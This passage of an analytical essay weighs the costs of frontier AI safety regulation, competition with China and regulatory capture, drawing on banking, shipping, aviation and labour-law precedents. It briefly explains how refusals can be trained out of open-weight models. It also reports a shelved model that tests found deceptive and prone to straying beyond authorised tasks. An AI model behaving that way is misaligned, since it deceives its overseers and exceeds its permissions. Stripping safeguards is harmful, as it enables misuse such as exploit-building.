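Safeguards are also easy to remove. A filter that runs on the developer's servers doesn't come with the download. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with the weights can remove most of the refusals by training it further on examples of obedient answers. This takes far less computing power than the original training. Developers therefore need to test what the model can do with its safeguards removed. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data gives more lasting protection,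 though a user can try to train the model on that material later.

Open models already have some dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each. A software company could ask OpenAI to block requests for such attacks, but nobody can block them on a copy of GLM that an attacker runs on their own hardware.

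Regulators therefore have to act before a model is published, and they can do so if the developer is American or European. Amazon's revenue is far above $500 million, so the three state laws apply to it if Ergo passed the compute threshold. The EU exempts open-source developers from some duties, but not if their models pose a systemic risk. Once a Chinese model is public, regulators can reach only the businesses that host it or build products on it. They could require a cloud company to test Kimi before offering it to customers, or to add its own filters. Most businesses would rather rent a model than run it themselves, so this would protect Alder from some unfair competition, but it would do little to stop an attacker who can run the model on a few chips of their own.

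### Would regulation lose the race with China?

Because these rules have so many gaps, lawmakers have to consider how far a national rule would set back American developers if Chinese developers ignored it. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, late 2025) that the present rules cost too little to matter. He estimated that the United States had ten times as much AI computing power as China and that safety laws would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training. On those figures, the lead would shrink from 10-fold to about 9.8-fold.

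The compute used for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, so a tenfold lead in compute equals about 17 months. A 2% rise in costs sets a developer back by four or five days. Selling advanced Nvidia chips to China would do far more to shrink the lead. Alexander cites an estimate that the sales could reduce it to about twofold, a loss of about a year. Alexander also complains that some people who oppose safety rules because of China support those sales.

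Developments since then have weakened one of Alexander's premises. If compute alone determined progress, the best Chinese models would be more than a year behind, but by most public measures they are three or four months behind. Distillation, better algorithms and hidden American progress may each explain part of the difference. Five days is still a small part of a 93-day lead, so Alexander's conclusion still holds for laws like SB 53, which mostly require disclosure. Those laws may also help protect the lead, because they press companies to disclose how they protect their model weights from theft.

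Stronger safety measures take up more of the lead. By the same calculation, OpenAI's 20% compute overhead for monitoring would take up about six weeks if it applied to all of a developer's work. Two months of testing before release equals two thirds of Kimi's lag, but a company can keep developing its next model while it tests the current one, so it mainly loses customers.

Abiri argues that short leads are a reason to regulate, because it makes no sense to give up lasting safety for an advantage that disappears in months. This argument is persuasive if the lead will disappear anyway. Someone who thinks the next few months could decide who automates AI research first will draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, and Abiri's figures on how fast leads shrink can't settle that disagreement.

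The China objection is most serious for limits on speed, the rules that had the largest effect in Gan's model. Gan's milder rule delays the finish by up to 12 months. If it bound only American companies, a Chinese developer three months behind them could finish nine months ahead. A developer that relied on distillation would slow down once it caught up, because it would have no stronger model to copy, but one that could advance by itself would not. The disagreement between Washington and the Chinese developers over distillation is therefore important for a limit on speed.

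## What does compliance cost, and does it protect the largest firms?

Alexander's claim that safety laws would hardly affect the race with China depends on his estimate that they add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model. Most developers could afford an increase that small, but if compliance costs much more, rules meant to stop a race to the bottom could leave the domestic market to the few companies that can afford the legal staff.

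### Alexander's estimate and a reply

In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. He assumes that a large company, which pays higher salaries, might spend $25 million on similar work. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost far more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1%. He allows perhaps another 1% for later laws that might require outside audits and chips that reveal their location.

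Nine tenths of the first 1% therefore comes from the impressions of a few unnamed insiders. The percentage also depends on the size of the training run. Training a model that reaches California's threshold costs roughly $140 million. A $25 million testing programme adds almost 18% to that cost, but 0.1% to the cost of a $25 billion model.

Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* accepts most of Alexander's points but objects that no company can keep safety work separate from everything else it does, and that the extra coordination slows down the whole organisation. For example, about 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees (2.5%) work in its legal department, but the blogger thinks the strain on the business is far greater than 2.5%.

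Alexander replied in the comments at Strange Loop Canon that his tenfold markup already covered this friction. The blogger then accepted 1% to 2% as a reasonable estimate of the extra cost, but said that friction limits how fast a company can move, which is different from a tax. Neither has measured the slowdown. The Facebook example gives only the size of the department, and many of those lawyers presumably work on matters unrelated to safety.

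Still, a delay can hurt a developer more than an added expense. A 2% rise in costs sets a developer back by four or five days, by the calculation used earlier for the race with China. A review that held up every release by two weeks would set it back about three times as far, though it might add almost nothing to the training budget.

### Official estimates

Official estimates mostly cover paperwork. Under President Biden's executive order, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of very large models file quarterly reports. It expected the reports to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across no more than 15 companies (Rinehart 2025, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*). With 15 companies, each would spend 333 hours, or about $33,000 at $100 an hour for a lawyer. Three industry groups objected that the estimate was far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency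 payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 per company. Even the top of that range is less than 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year.

Such estimates can be badly wrong in either direction. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 of them in 2018 and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Rinehart asked three chatbots to estimate the first-year work for the reporting rule, and their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. None of these figures includes the safety work itself, such as running a test, which can take weeks even though reporting the result may take only a few hours.

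Governments also spend money on enforcement and may charge developers for it. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 lists the state's expenses, including an "unknown but potentially significant" amount for enforcing the whistleblower rules. A separate proposal would create a state commission to oversee certain frontier developers. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expects the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid from new fees, assessments and penalties. For example, if five developers split a $50 million budget equally, each would pay $10 million.

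The law adds little cost for a company that was already careful. Anthropic says much of its SB 53 compliance framework evolved from practices it had followed for years. A developer that had done no safety work would have to pay for everything the law requires. A common rule is supposed to raise Birch's costs more than Alder's in this way, but Birch may well complain that Alder wrote the rule for its own benefit.

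### What delay and lost performance have cost

Safety measures have recently taken developers time as well as money. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people authorised. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2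 Astra, in November, so customers waited about a month longer for an upgrade.

In the example of Alder and Birch, a month off the market costs Alder $150 million because it has nothing else to sell. OpenAI could keep selling its existing models while it waited, so it mainly lost customers who would have paid for the improvement or who switched to a rival's better model. A delay costs more when rivals' models are further ahead of the models the delayed company already sells.

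Amodei announced on 30 November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The commercial cost could be larger, because Anthropic may be selling an older model for six more weeks, almost half of the 93 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models.

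No law required either company to wait, so the two cases are evidence of the burden that safety places on a careful developer. A law that mostly requires disclosure would add a much smaller burden.

The clearest recent case of lost performance is that of the Chinese company Moonshot, which removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

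That may not have cost it many sales. Few customers choose a model for its ability to break into computers, and a company selling access to a model would want to block many such requests anyway. Kimi still came second on a widely used index of general ability. But removing hacking skill could lose a developer more sales than removing a dangerous skill that hardly anyone has an honest use for. Security firms pay for hacking skill because they test their clients' networks by attacking them, and programmers want a model that can find the same weaknesses in order to fix them. With a score of 81%, the model also still has a lot of hacking ability, and removing the rest might have done more harm to its ordinary programming.

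### Why fixed costs favour large companies

A company pays a fixed cost whatever its size. If a compliance programme costs $10 million a year, its share of revenue looks like this:

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.02% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% |
| $500 million | 2% |
| $100 million | 10% |

The expense would take the entire profit of a company that made 10% on $100 million of sales, but it would barely affect the largest company in the table.

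Costs that grow with the business don't favour large firms in this way. If safety monitoring takes 20% extra compute, it raises every developer's compute bill by about the same proportion. Delay is harder on small companies because they have fewer other products to bring in revenue. A start-up that spends $30 million a month and has $180 million in the bank would spend a third of its cash during a two-month testing delay.

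For frontier developers, though, compliance is a much smaller barrier than the cost of computing. The $10 million programme costs about 7% as much as a single training run at California's threshold. Kahn describes a post in which Amodei says that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much compute to train and run. That tendency would exist without any safety law.

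Rules that cover everyone who uses AI are a bigger threat to small businesses. Rinehart describes California privacy rules that require risk assessments of some companies that handle personal data. The official estimate was 120 hours of work per business, or $6,768. If all 52,326 companies under the state's privacy law had to comply, they would spend about $354 million in the first year. Alexander thinks frontier safety laws are cheap to comply with, but he worries about Colorado's 2024 AI law, which requires yearly impact assessments from institutions that use AI to make decisions, such as schools and hospitals. He fears that some niches will end up with one big supplier that has a good legal team.

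### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think the largest developers want regulation because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. They call this regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to serve their own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks also blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. In August 2026 he warned against "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval.

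The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz make a more general argument in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024). They write that successful start-ups grow into dominant companies and then use their political influence to "pull the rope ladder up behind them", creating "a wall of laws and regulations" that newcomers cannot climb. Andreessen had warned the year before of a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Their firm invests in start-ups, so it would gain if start-ups escaped regulation. Anthropic also has money at stake, and we can't tell which side is right from their financial interests.

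The writer Cory Doctorow argues in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products* (2026) that the American giants "would love to stop battling each other and be protected from China" and may have found a story that makes this possible.

Amodei replies that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a certain level, or cover only the most advanced models. In its post on SB 53, Anthropic says requirements should apply "only to established frontier developers building the most capable models". Its June proposal would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

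This is a good reply to the charge that these laws crush start-ups. The $100 million company in the table would owe a 10% share only if the law covered it, and the company-size thresholds in the American laws exempt it from most of the duties even if it trains a frontier model. None of the three state laws requires permission to release a model, so they don't create Sacks's queue for approval either. The charge is stronger in Europe, where the duties for the largest models apply regardless of the developer's revenue.

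Large companies have not always asked for smaller ones to be fully exempt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told lawmakers in 2023 that he did not want to slow down smaller start-ups, but added, "We still need them to comply with things." Exempt companies can also suffer indirectly. A start-up that builds its product on a free open-weight model would lose its cheapest source of models if a safety rule stopped developers from publishing them. Amodei says he wants rules that allow open weights while dealing with their risks, but a start-up would need to see the details to know whether they would help.

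Size thresholds do not answer Doctorow's objection. If a law makes Alder and Birch both hold back new models for two months, they avoid a costly race, and their customers get the models later. If the two companies secretly agreed to the same delay, competition authorities would call them a cartel. The required delay differs from the cartel's only if it makes the public safer, which depends on how dangerous the models are and whether the tests find the danger.

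The proposals would also give large developers some protection from Chinese competition. Anthropic (2026) proposes official channels for large developers to report attempts to distil their models to the government and to each other. This could keep dangerous abilities away from careless companies, and it would also protect the large developers' sales from a cheaper competitor.

A company that wants to be careful has a legitimate reason to ask for regulation, because slowing down alone is expensive. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow development without help from regulators. But a company that wanted protection from competitors would make the same request, so the text of a rule is better evidence of whom it protects than the motives of its supporters. The thresholds that determine which developers American rules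 cover are hard to explain as a plan to exclude start-ups.

### When safety pressure helps newcomers

Stricter safety rules for large companies might even make it easier to compete with them. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an established company and a newcomer that wants to enter its market. Each trains a simple statistical model on examples. Every example has one answer that is best for performance and another that is best for safety, and the company chooses how many examples to label with each. Labeling more examples with the safe answer makes the product safer but less useful.

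Jagadeesan and colleagues calculate how many training examples a newcomer needs to match an incumbent. In their model, customers buy the product that performs best, but a company's reputation suffers if its product strays too far from the safe answers. The limit is stricter for the incumbent, because regulators and the public watch it more closely.

Even with unlimited data, the incumbent can't perform perfectly, because the safe answers pull its product away from the most useful ones. Call the resulting loss of performance G. It is larger when the incumbent's safety limit is stricter or when safety and performance conflict more. A newcomer with no safety limit can label everything for performance, and its error shrinks in proportion to N^(−ν) as its number of examples, N, grows. Leaving out constants, it catches up when

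N = G^(−1/ν)

With ν = 0.34, a value estimated from language models, doubling G cuts the data the newcomer needs to about an eighth. A newcomer with limited data can therefore overtake an incumbent with unlimited data.

Something similar happens when the incumbent's data is large but limited. At first, the newcomer needs about as much data as the incumbent has. Over a middle range, a tenfold increase in the incumbent's data raises the newcomer's requirement only 5.6-fold, and beyond that range further increases barely raise it. The incumbent benefits less and less from extra data because it is serving two goals.

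The newcomer's advantage depends on being allowed to be less safe. If it faces a safety limit too, the amount of data it needs depends on how much less performance it loses than the incumbent. Against an incumbent with unlimited data, each halving of that difference multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about 8, and by 15 or more once the difference is small. With equal limits, the newcomer never catches up. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that newcomers enter by committing more safety violations, which leads to "a race to the bottom for safety".

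Applying the same rule to newcomers and incumbents would remove this advantage, so regulators may have to choose between easier entry and equal duties for equal risk. The choice is easier when a small company's models are less dangerous, because lighter duties then don't add much risk. Jagadeesan and colleagues' economic model leaves out fixed compliance costs, which make entry harder, and doesn't cover whether the newcomer survives after entering. It also assumes that safety reduces performance. Where it doesn't, as may be true of some of the cyberattack material that Moonshot removed, a stricter rule for the incumbent does little to help the newcomer.

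### Growing past the threshold

A company that succeeds eventually loses its exemption. Under SB 53, a frontier developer has only the basic duties if its revenue last year was $499 million, but it needs the full programme if its revenue was $501 million. If the programme costs the assumed $10 million and the profit margin is 10%, the developer would need another $100 million in sales to cover it.

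That gives the company a reason to stay small for a while, and firms in other industries sometimes stay just below such limits. The company could postpone a large contract until January or use better algorithms to keep its next model below 10^26 operations. A fast-growing start-up would probably do neither. If its sales double every year, the programme's cost falls from 2% of revenue to 1% within 12 months, and turning customers away would cost far more.

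A start-up could also sell itself to a larger company. California counts the revenue of whoever controls a developer, so a start-up that Google bought would face the full duties, but Google already employs the testers and lawyers needed to meet them. Any saving on compliance would be small compared with the price of a successful AI company, and might lead to a sale only in a few cases where the decision was already close. In those cases, a rule that exempts small companies would still help the largest by removing a future competitor.

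Legislators can make the step smaller. The FRONTIER Act spreads its duties over two tiers, although companies in the first must already pay for a yearly audit. A law could also give newly covered companies a year to build up their programmes, as long as they ran the most important safety tests from the start.

### Who writes the standards

Detailed standards can favour large companies without mentioning size. Frontier developers know more than almost anyone else about testing frontier models, so a regulator needs their advice. But a standard based on what they already do costs them little to meet, while a newcomer has to build everything from scratch. A newcomer has room to find a cheaper method if the standard requires a result, such as showing that a model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, rather than a particular committee or a team of a certain size.

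Companies may also use their influence to keep rules weak. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about which outcomes would amount to regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues define capture as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare above public welfare. By that definition, a rule that is too lenient counts as much as one that keeps rivals out. They list safety among the goals that capture could hinder.

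Anthropic now faces both accusations. According to *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026), it was offering federal lawmakers its own bill in October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe, defined much as in California's law. Sacks thinks Anthropic's rules would be too heavy for its competitors, while Merchant dismisses the bill as "a bad joke". Merchant's objection seems stronger on this point, because a regulator can seldom prove in advance that a catastrophe is imminent.

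California and New York largely avoid the fight over standards by letting each developer write its own framework. This gives large companies fewer rules to shape in their favor, but it also lets Birch promise very little. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements, which could prevent such weak promises but would give companies much more reason to lobby the department.

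Anthropic's June framework includes some protections against this. At least once a year, an agency would review which developers the law covers, with advice from industry, academia, other parts of government and civil society. Outside evaluators could not have a financial interest in the developer they judged, and might be paid from a common fund. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

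These measures would make evaluators more independent, but someone still has to decide which tests they run and what counts as a pass. Anthropic also recommends that the government build its own ability to test models. A regulator with its own testers could check whether a requirement that the largest companies recommend makes models safer or only costs newcomers money.

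## What have common safety rules done in other industries?

Banks, shipowners and airlines have faced Alder's problem, in which careless companies undercut those that pay for safety. Governments responded with common rules, and researchers have measured some of the effects of those for banks and tankers. French labour law and American banking law also provide evidence of how companies behave when duties begin at a certain company size.

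### Banks and the 8% minimum

A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have put in, plus the profits it has kept. Capital absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, so more of it makes a bank safer. But capital is expensive, because shareholders want a higher return than depositors. Suppose shareholders expect 15% a year and depositors 5%. A bank that funds 8% of its loans with capital pays an average of 5.8% for its money, and a bank that funds only 3% this way pays 5.3%. On a loan of $1 billion, the second bank can charge $5 million less a year. Depositors have little reason to demand extra interest for the risk if they expect the bank's government to rescue it.

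Cheap funding helped Japanese banks capture more than a third of international lending by the late 1980s, according to *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (Wagster, 1996). American banks, meanwhile, were in trouble. The nine largest had lent Mexico, Argentina and Brazil the equivalent of 140% of their capital, and all three countries became unable to pay, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. American regulators wanted their banks to hold more capital without losing more business to Japanese banks.

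In the Basel Accord of 1988, regulators from twelve industrial countries agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to a company, but only $4 for every $100 of home mortgages. National regulators enforced the rule because their committee in Basel had no legal power.

To test whether the Accord removed the Japanese banks' advantage, Wagster measured its effect on bank shareholders' wealth. If investors had expected Japanese banks to lose their cheap funding, the banks' shares should have fallen. Instead, shareholders of Japanese banks gained 31.63%, while the effect on shareholders of other banks was not significant. Wagster concludes that the pricing advantage probably survived. Quillin, who studied how Japan implemented the Accord, adds that Japan had a lot of influence over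 the final text and that financial markets saw the Accord as a victory for Japanese banks.

Share prices reflect only what investors expected. But Scott and Iwahara (1995), in *In Search of a Level Playing Field*, studied how the two countries applied the Accord and also concluded that it had not made competition between American and Japanese banks significantly more equal. They attribute this to differences in government safety nets, accounting, tax and regulatory style.

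Lenient accounting alone can make a common minimum for bank capital ineffective. Suppose a bank has $100 million of company loans and $8 million of capital, just enough to meet an 8% minimum, and borrowers will never repay $5 million of the loans. If the regulator makes the bank write off the bad loans now, its capital drops to $3 million and it falls below the minimum, but if the regulator lets it wait, it still reports 8% and passes.

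Japan eased the rule in other ways. Its banks could count part of the unrealised gains on shares they owned as capital, and the 1998 Land Revaluation Law raised their official capital further. *Revisiting the Level Playing Field* (Allen and Chakraborty, 2007) treats that law as a departure from the Basel standard. Japan also applied the 8% minimum only to banks with international business. Domestic banks needed 4%, and some banks that had aimed for 8% later switched to the lower standard.

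The Accord still had some effect. *The wealth effects of the risk-based capital requirement* (1990) found that shares in large banks generally fell when the Basel Committee announced its plan, and that the banks furthest below the new minimum lost the most. In Japan, lending came to depend more on how much capital a bank had, but only at international banks. The Cato Institute argues, however, that the risk categories encouraged banks to take bigger risks without a matching increase in capital. For example, a loan to a shaky company required the same $8 of capital as a loan to a sound one but earned more interest.

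The closest parallel in AI is a minimum share of compute for safety, which Gan modelled and which SB 27 would allow California to set. The same 10% minimum could be less strict for Birch than for Alder, because Birch could meet it by relabelling ordinary product testing as safety research. Somebody would have to define safety work and check the accounts, just as bank regulators have to define capital. AI regulators would also be less sure that a higher minimum was better. Bank regulators could agree on that because capital absorbs losses of every kind, whereas using 10% of compute for safety might make one developer's models much safer and do nothing for another's.

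### Oil tankers

About 0.4% of a tanker's oil clings to its tanks after delivery, or 400 tons on an average voyage. Captains used to wash some of the tanks with sea water and fill others with it as ballast to steady the empty ship, then pump the oily mixture overboard, because this was the cheapest way to get rid of the residue. Tankers dumped a million tons or more of oil a year this way, about twice as much as accidents spilled, according to *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995). Countries that cared about their beaches had little power to stop the dumping, since those with large shipping industries weren't much interested in doing so.

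MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, limited what captains could discharge and required large tankers to carry certain equipment. Near the coast the discharge could leave no visible trace, and farther out it could not exceed 60 litres a mile. The total for a voyage could not exceed 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity, which is less than 7 tons for an average tanker, a cut of about 98%. Large tankers built after 1982 needed separate tanks for ballast water and a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of sea water.

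| | Discharge limits | Equipment rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Careful procedures could save $17,000 of oil per voyage | Separate ballast tanks cost $5 million per ship, plus $1,500 per voyage |
| Who could detect a violation | Aircraft and naval patrols, or inspectors in oil-exporting countries | Inspectors in any port, or during construction |
| What could happen to a violator | Prosecution, in some cases only by the country where the ship was registered | Prosecution, or detention in port |
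| Compliance | Much lower | Much higher |

In *Regime design matters*, Mitchell (1994) found "dramatically higher" compliance with the equipment rules. Both kinds of rule covered the same countries over the same period, and shipowners had strong financial reasons to break either, so Mitchell attributes the difference to the rules' design.

The $17,000 saving went to the owner of the oil, so independent shipowners carrying another company's cargo had little reason to care about it. That is why the result was the opposite of what cost alone would suggest. Oil companies liked the limit on total discharges because it forced those shipowners to conserve the oil.

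The equipment rules were much easier to enforce. A discharge happens at sea and leaves little evidence of which ship was responsible, but inspectors can easily check whether a ship has a ballast tank. Mitchell also notes that governments could rely on existing inspection systems, and that the equipment prevented violations instead of just making them punishable. Ports could detain a ship without the equipment until it no longer threatened the sea. A detained tanker earns nothing, so its owner loses money immediately, without a court having to act.

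Port inspections also protect careful owners from competitors registered in countries that never joined MARPOL. Shipowners can register a vessel almost anywhere, so careless ones would otherwise choose a country outside the treaty. The treaty therefore requires its members to apply the rules to such ships as far as necessary to give them "no more favourable treatment". A ship from a member country carries a certificate that it meets the standards, and inspectors normally check only that certificate unless they have clear grounds for doubt. A ship from a non-member has no such certificate and can face more scrutiny, because inspectors may need to examine the ship itself.

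Most shipping countries had objected to the equipment rules as an unnecessary expense, but they agreed to them, largely to avoid a costlier American proposal for double hulls. Mitchell (1993) describes how leadership on the issue passed from Britain to the United States, which cared far more about the environment. A government with a large market can sometimes get a common rule by threatening to impose a harsher one alone. The EU could try this with AI, as long as developers would rather accept a common rule than leave Europe.

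Illegal dumping continued. *Marine Pollution* (2000), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted almost 2,400 confirmed cases of foreign ships illegally discharging oil, garbage or other harmful substances into American coastal waters between 1993 and 1998. The count covers all commercial ships, so it doesn't show how tankers behaved.

Many promises in AI safety frameworks resemble the discharge limits, because they concern what a developer does every day with no outsider watching. For example, an outsider can't easily tell whether Birch investigates every warning from its monitoring system. Other duties are more like the ballast tank requirement, because an inspector could confirm that an outside evaluator tested a model before its release, that no single employee can copy the weights, or that every chip in a data centre appears in a registry. Because new models replace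 old ones within months, such rules could also cover the whole AI market much faster than equipment rules covered the world's tankers.

But a ballast tank makes a ship cleaner whatever its captain intends, because the water in it never touches the oil. No known device makes an AI model safer regardless of its developer's intentions. A model that passes an outside test may still be dangerous, and developers might concentrate on whatever inspectors can see and neglect the rest. A tanker also has to enter a port to earn money, whereas a company can use a model for its own research without selling it.

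### Airlines from badly supervised countries

An airline can save money by skimping on maintenance or pilot training, and most passengers would never know. Its government is supposed to prevent this, but some governments regulate airlines poorly. After a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to work out how to assess foreign governments' oversight of their airlines.

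The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* checks whether a country can hold its airlines to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. It doesn't rate individual airlines. Before a foreign airline can get a permit to fly to the United States, the Department of Transportation asks the FAA about the airline's home regulator, and FAA staff normally visit the country to assess it. The FAA puts countries that meet the standards in Category 1 and those that don't in Category 2. A country can fall short because, for example, its regulator lacks trained staff or proper inspection procedures.

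Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States, with restrictions, but can't add new ones. The programme also covers airlines that sell seats under an American airline's flight numbers, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024). A foreign airline therefore can't avoid the assessment by having an American partner sell its seats.

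The FAA has used this power against friendly countries. Costa Rica had held a Category 1 rating since 1996 but lost it after a reassessment in October 2018, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. The FAA has also downgraded Mexico, according to OPSGROUP, a network of people who run international flights. The number of accidents the programme has prevented is hard to estimate, because flying became safer in most of the world over the same decades for many other reasons. But the programme clearly gives governments a reason not to neglect oversight, since doing so holds back their own airlines.

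The American chip controls also sort companies by country, but a Chinese developer can't escape them by persuading its government to supervise AI better. A Category 2 country can regain its rating by improving its regulator. A similar programme for AI could give foreign governments the same opportunity, which is close to what Belfield proposes for chips. It could also cover American cloud companies that sell a foreign model under their own names, as the aviation programme covers shared flight numbers. But a careful airline suffers for its government's failings, and a careful AI developer would too.

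The ban on new services would be much harsher in AI. An airline can make money from the same routes for years, but a developer that couldn't release new models would soon be selling an outdated product. Even a short ban might make it lose most of its customers.

Anthropic bases its proposal for regulating AI developers on the FAA. Under the proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its safety tests. The FAA is a good example of how to stop a race, because neither Boeing nor Airbus can get ahead by selling an airliner that regulators have not certified, so neither gains much by skipping the tests.

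The comparison is weaker for the tests themselves. Engineers know roughly what load a wing must bear, and they can test one by bending it until it breaks. AI evaluators don't agree on how much help with a biological weapon is too much, or on how to prove that a model isn't hiding an ability. Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". The programme for foreign airlines depends even more on settled standards, because the FAA judges other countries' regulators by ICAO's rules, and AI has no equivalent body.

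Aviation regulators also learned much of what they know from crashes, which would be an unacceptable way to learn about the worst AI accidents. Anthropic itself expects that the comparison may not last, because the most powerful AI systems could come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

### French firms with 49 employees

Rules that apply only to the largest companies give smaller ones a reason not to grow. The clearest evidence comes from France, where many labour laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. Among other duties, the firm must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and send the government monthly details of its employment contracts.

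Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007. Normally, the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. In France, it rises just below 50 employees and then drops sharply. Of firms with 49 employees, 12% kept exactly the same headcount for two years running, compared with 4% of firms with 47 employees and 2% of firms with 52.

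The pattern can also be used to estimate what the duties cost. If the cost were the same for every firm above the threshold, firms would cluster at 49 workers and leave a gap just above, but firms far above the threshold would not be less common. In France, those firms are also scarcer than the pattern below the threshold would predict, so the cost must grow with the number of workers. Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties cost a firm 2.3% of an average wage per worker, minus a fixed 0.94 of an average wage for the whole firm. The fixed reduction may reflect savings that firms find once the law makes them keep better records.

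| Employees | Yearly cost of the extra duties, in average wages |
|---|---|
| 49 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 1.4 |
| 500 | 10.6 |

The 50th employee therefore triggers a cost of only about €6,700 a year. This can still stop a firm from growing if growth would bring little extra profit. For instance, a firm that would ideally have 52 workers loses very little by stopping at 49.

Firms splitting in two can't fully explain the cluster of firms just below the threshold, because Garicano and colleagues found the same cluster among firms that don't belong to a larger group. They also doubt that many firms lie about their size, because workers are hard to hide and France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Some firms just below the threshold seem to get more work out of their existing staff, as annual hours per worker are about 3.6% higher there.

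The main estimate is that these laws cost France 3.4% of GDP, but very little of that is due to firms stopping at 49 employees. If wages could adjust fully, the cost would be 1.3% of GDP, almost all of it from the duties themselves. Only 0.02% would come from too many people working for the wrong firms. The 3.4% estimate is higher mainly because French wages don't fall enough to offset the cost, which causes unemployment. Neither estimate includes benefits to society, such as lower public health spending if the safety committees prevent accidents.

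### American banks at $50 billion

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress put stricter rules on banks with more than $50 billion in assets. These banks had to hold more capital and ready cash, and undergo regular stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a severe recession. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $100 billion immediately and to $250 billion by November 2019, as the law firm Skadden (2019) explains. Regulators kept some of the stricter rules for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. Their 2019 framework sorts banks with at least $100 billion into four categories, with stricter rules for larger or riskier banks.

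Researchers could therefore compare how banks behaved before and after a threshold moved. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) looked at bank sizes from 2016 to 2023. Banks clustered just below the old $50 billion threshold. When it disappeared, the cluster shrank, and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often as before. New clusters then appeared just below $100 billion and, less clearly, just below $250 billion.

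Smaller steps in regulation seem to cause less avoidance, judging by the difference between the two new clusters. A bank that reaches $100 billion faces stress tests and cash requirements for the first time, whereas one that reaches $250 billion mostly faces tighter versions of rules it already follows. But only four banks grew past $100 billion before the rules changed and five after, and pandemic deposits and inflation were making banks larger anyway.

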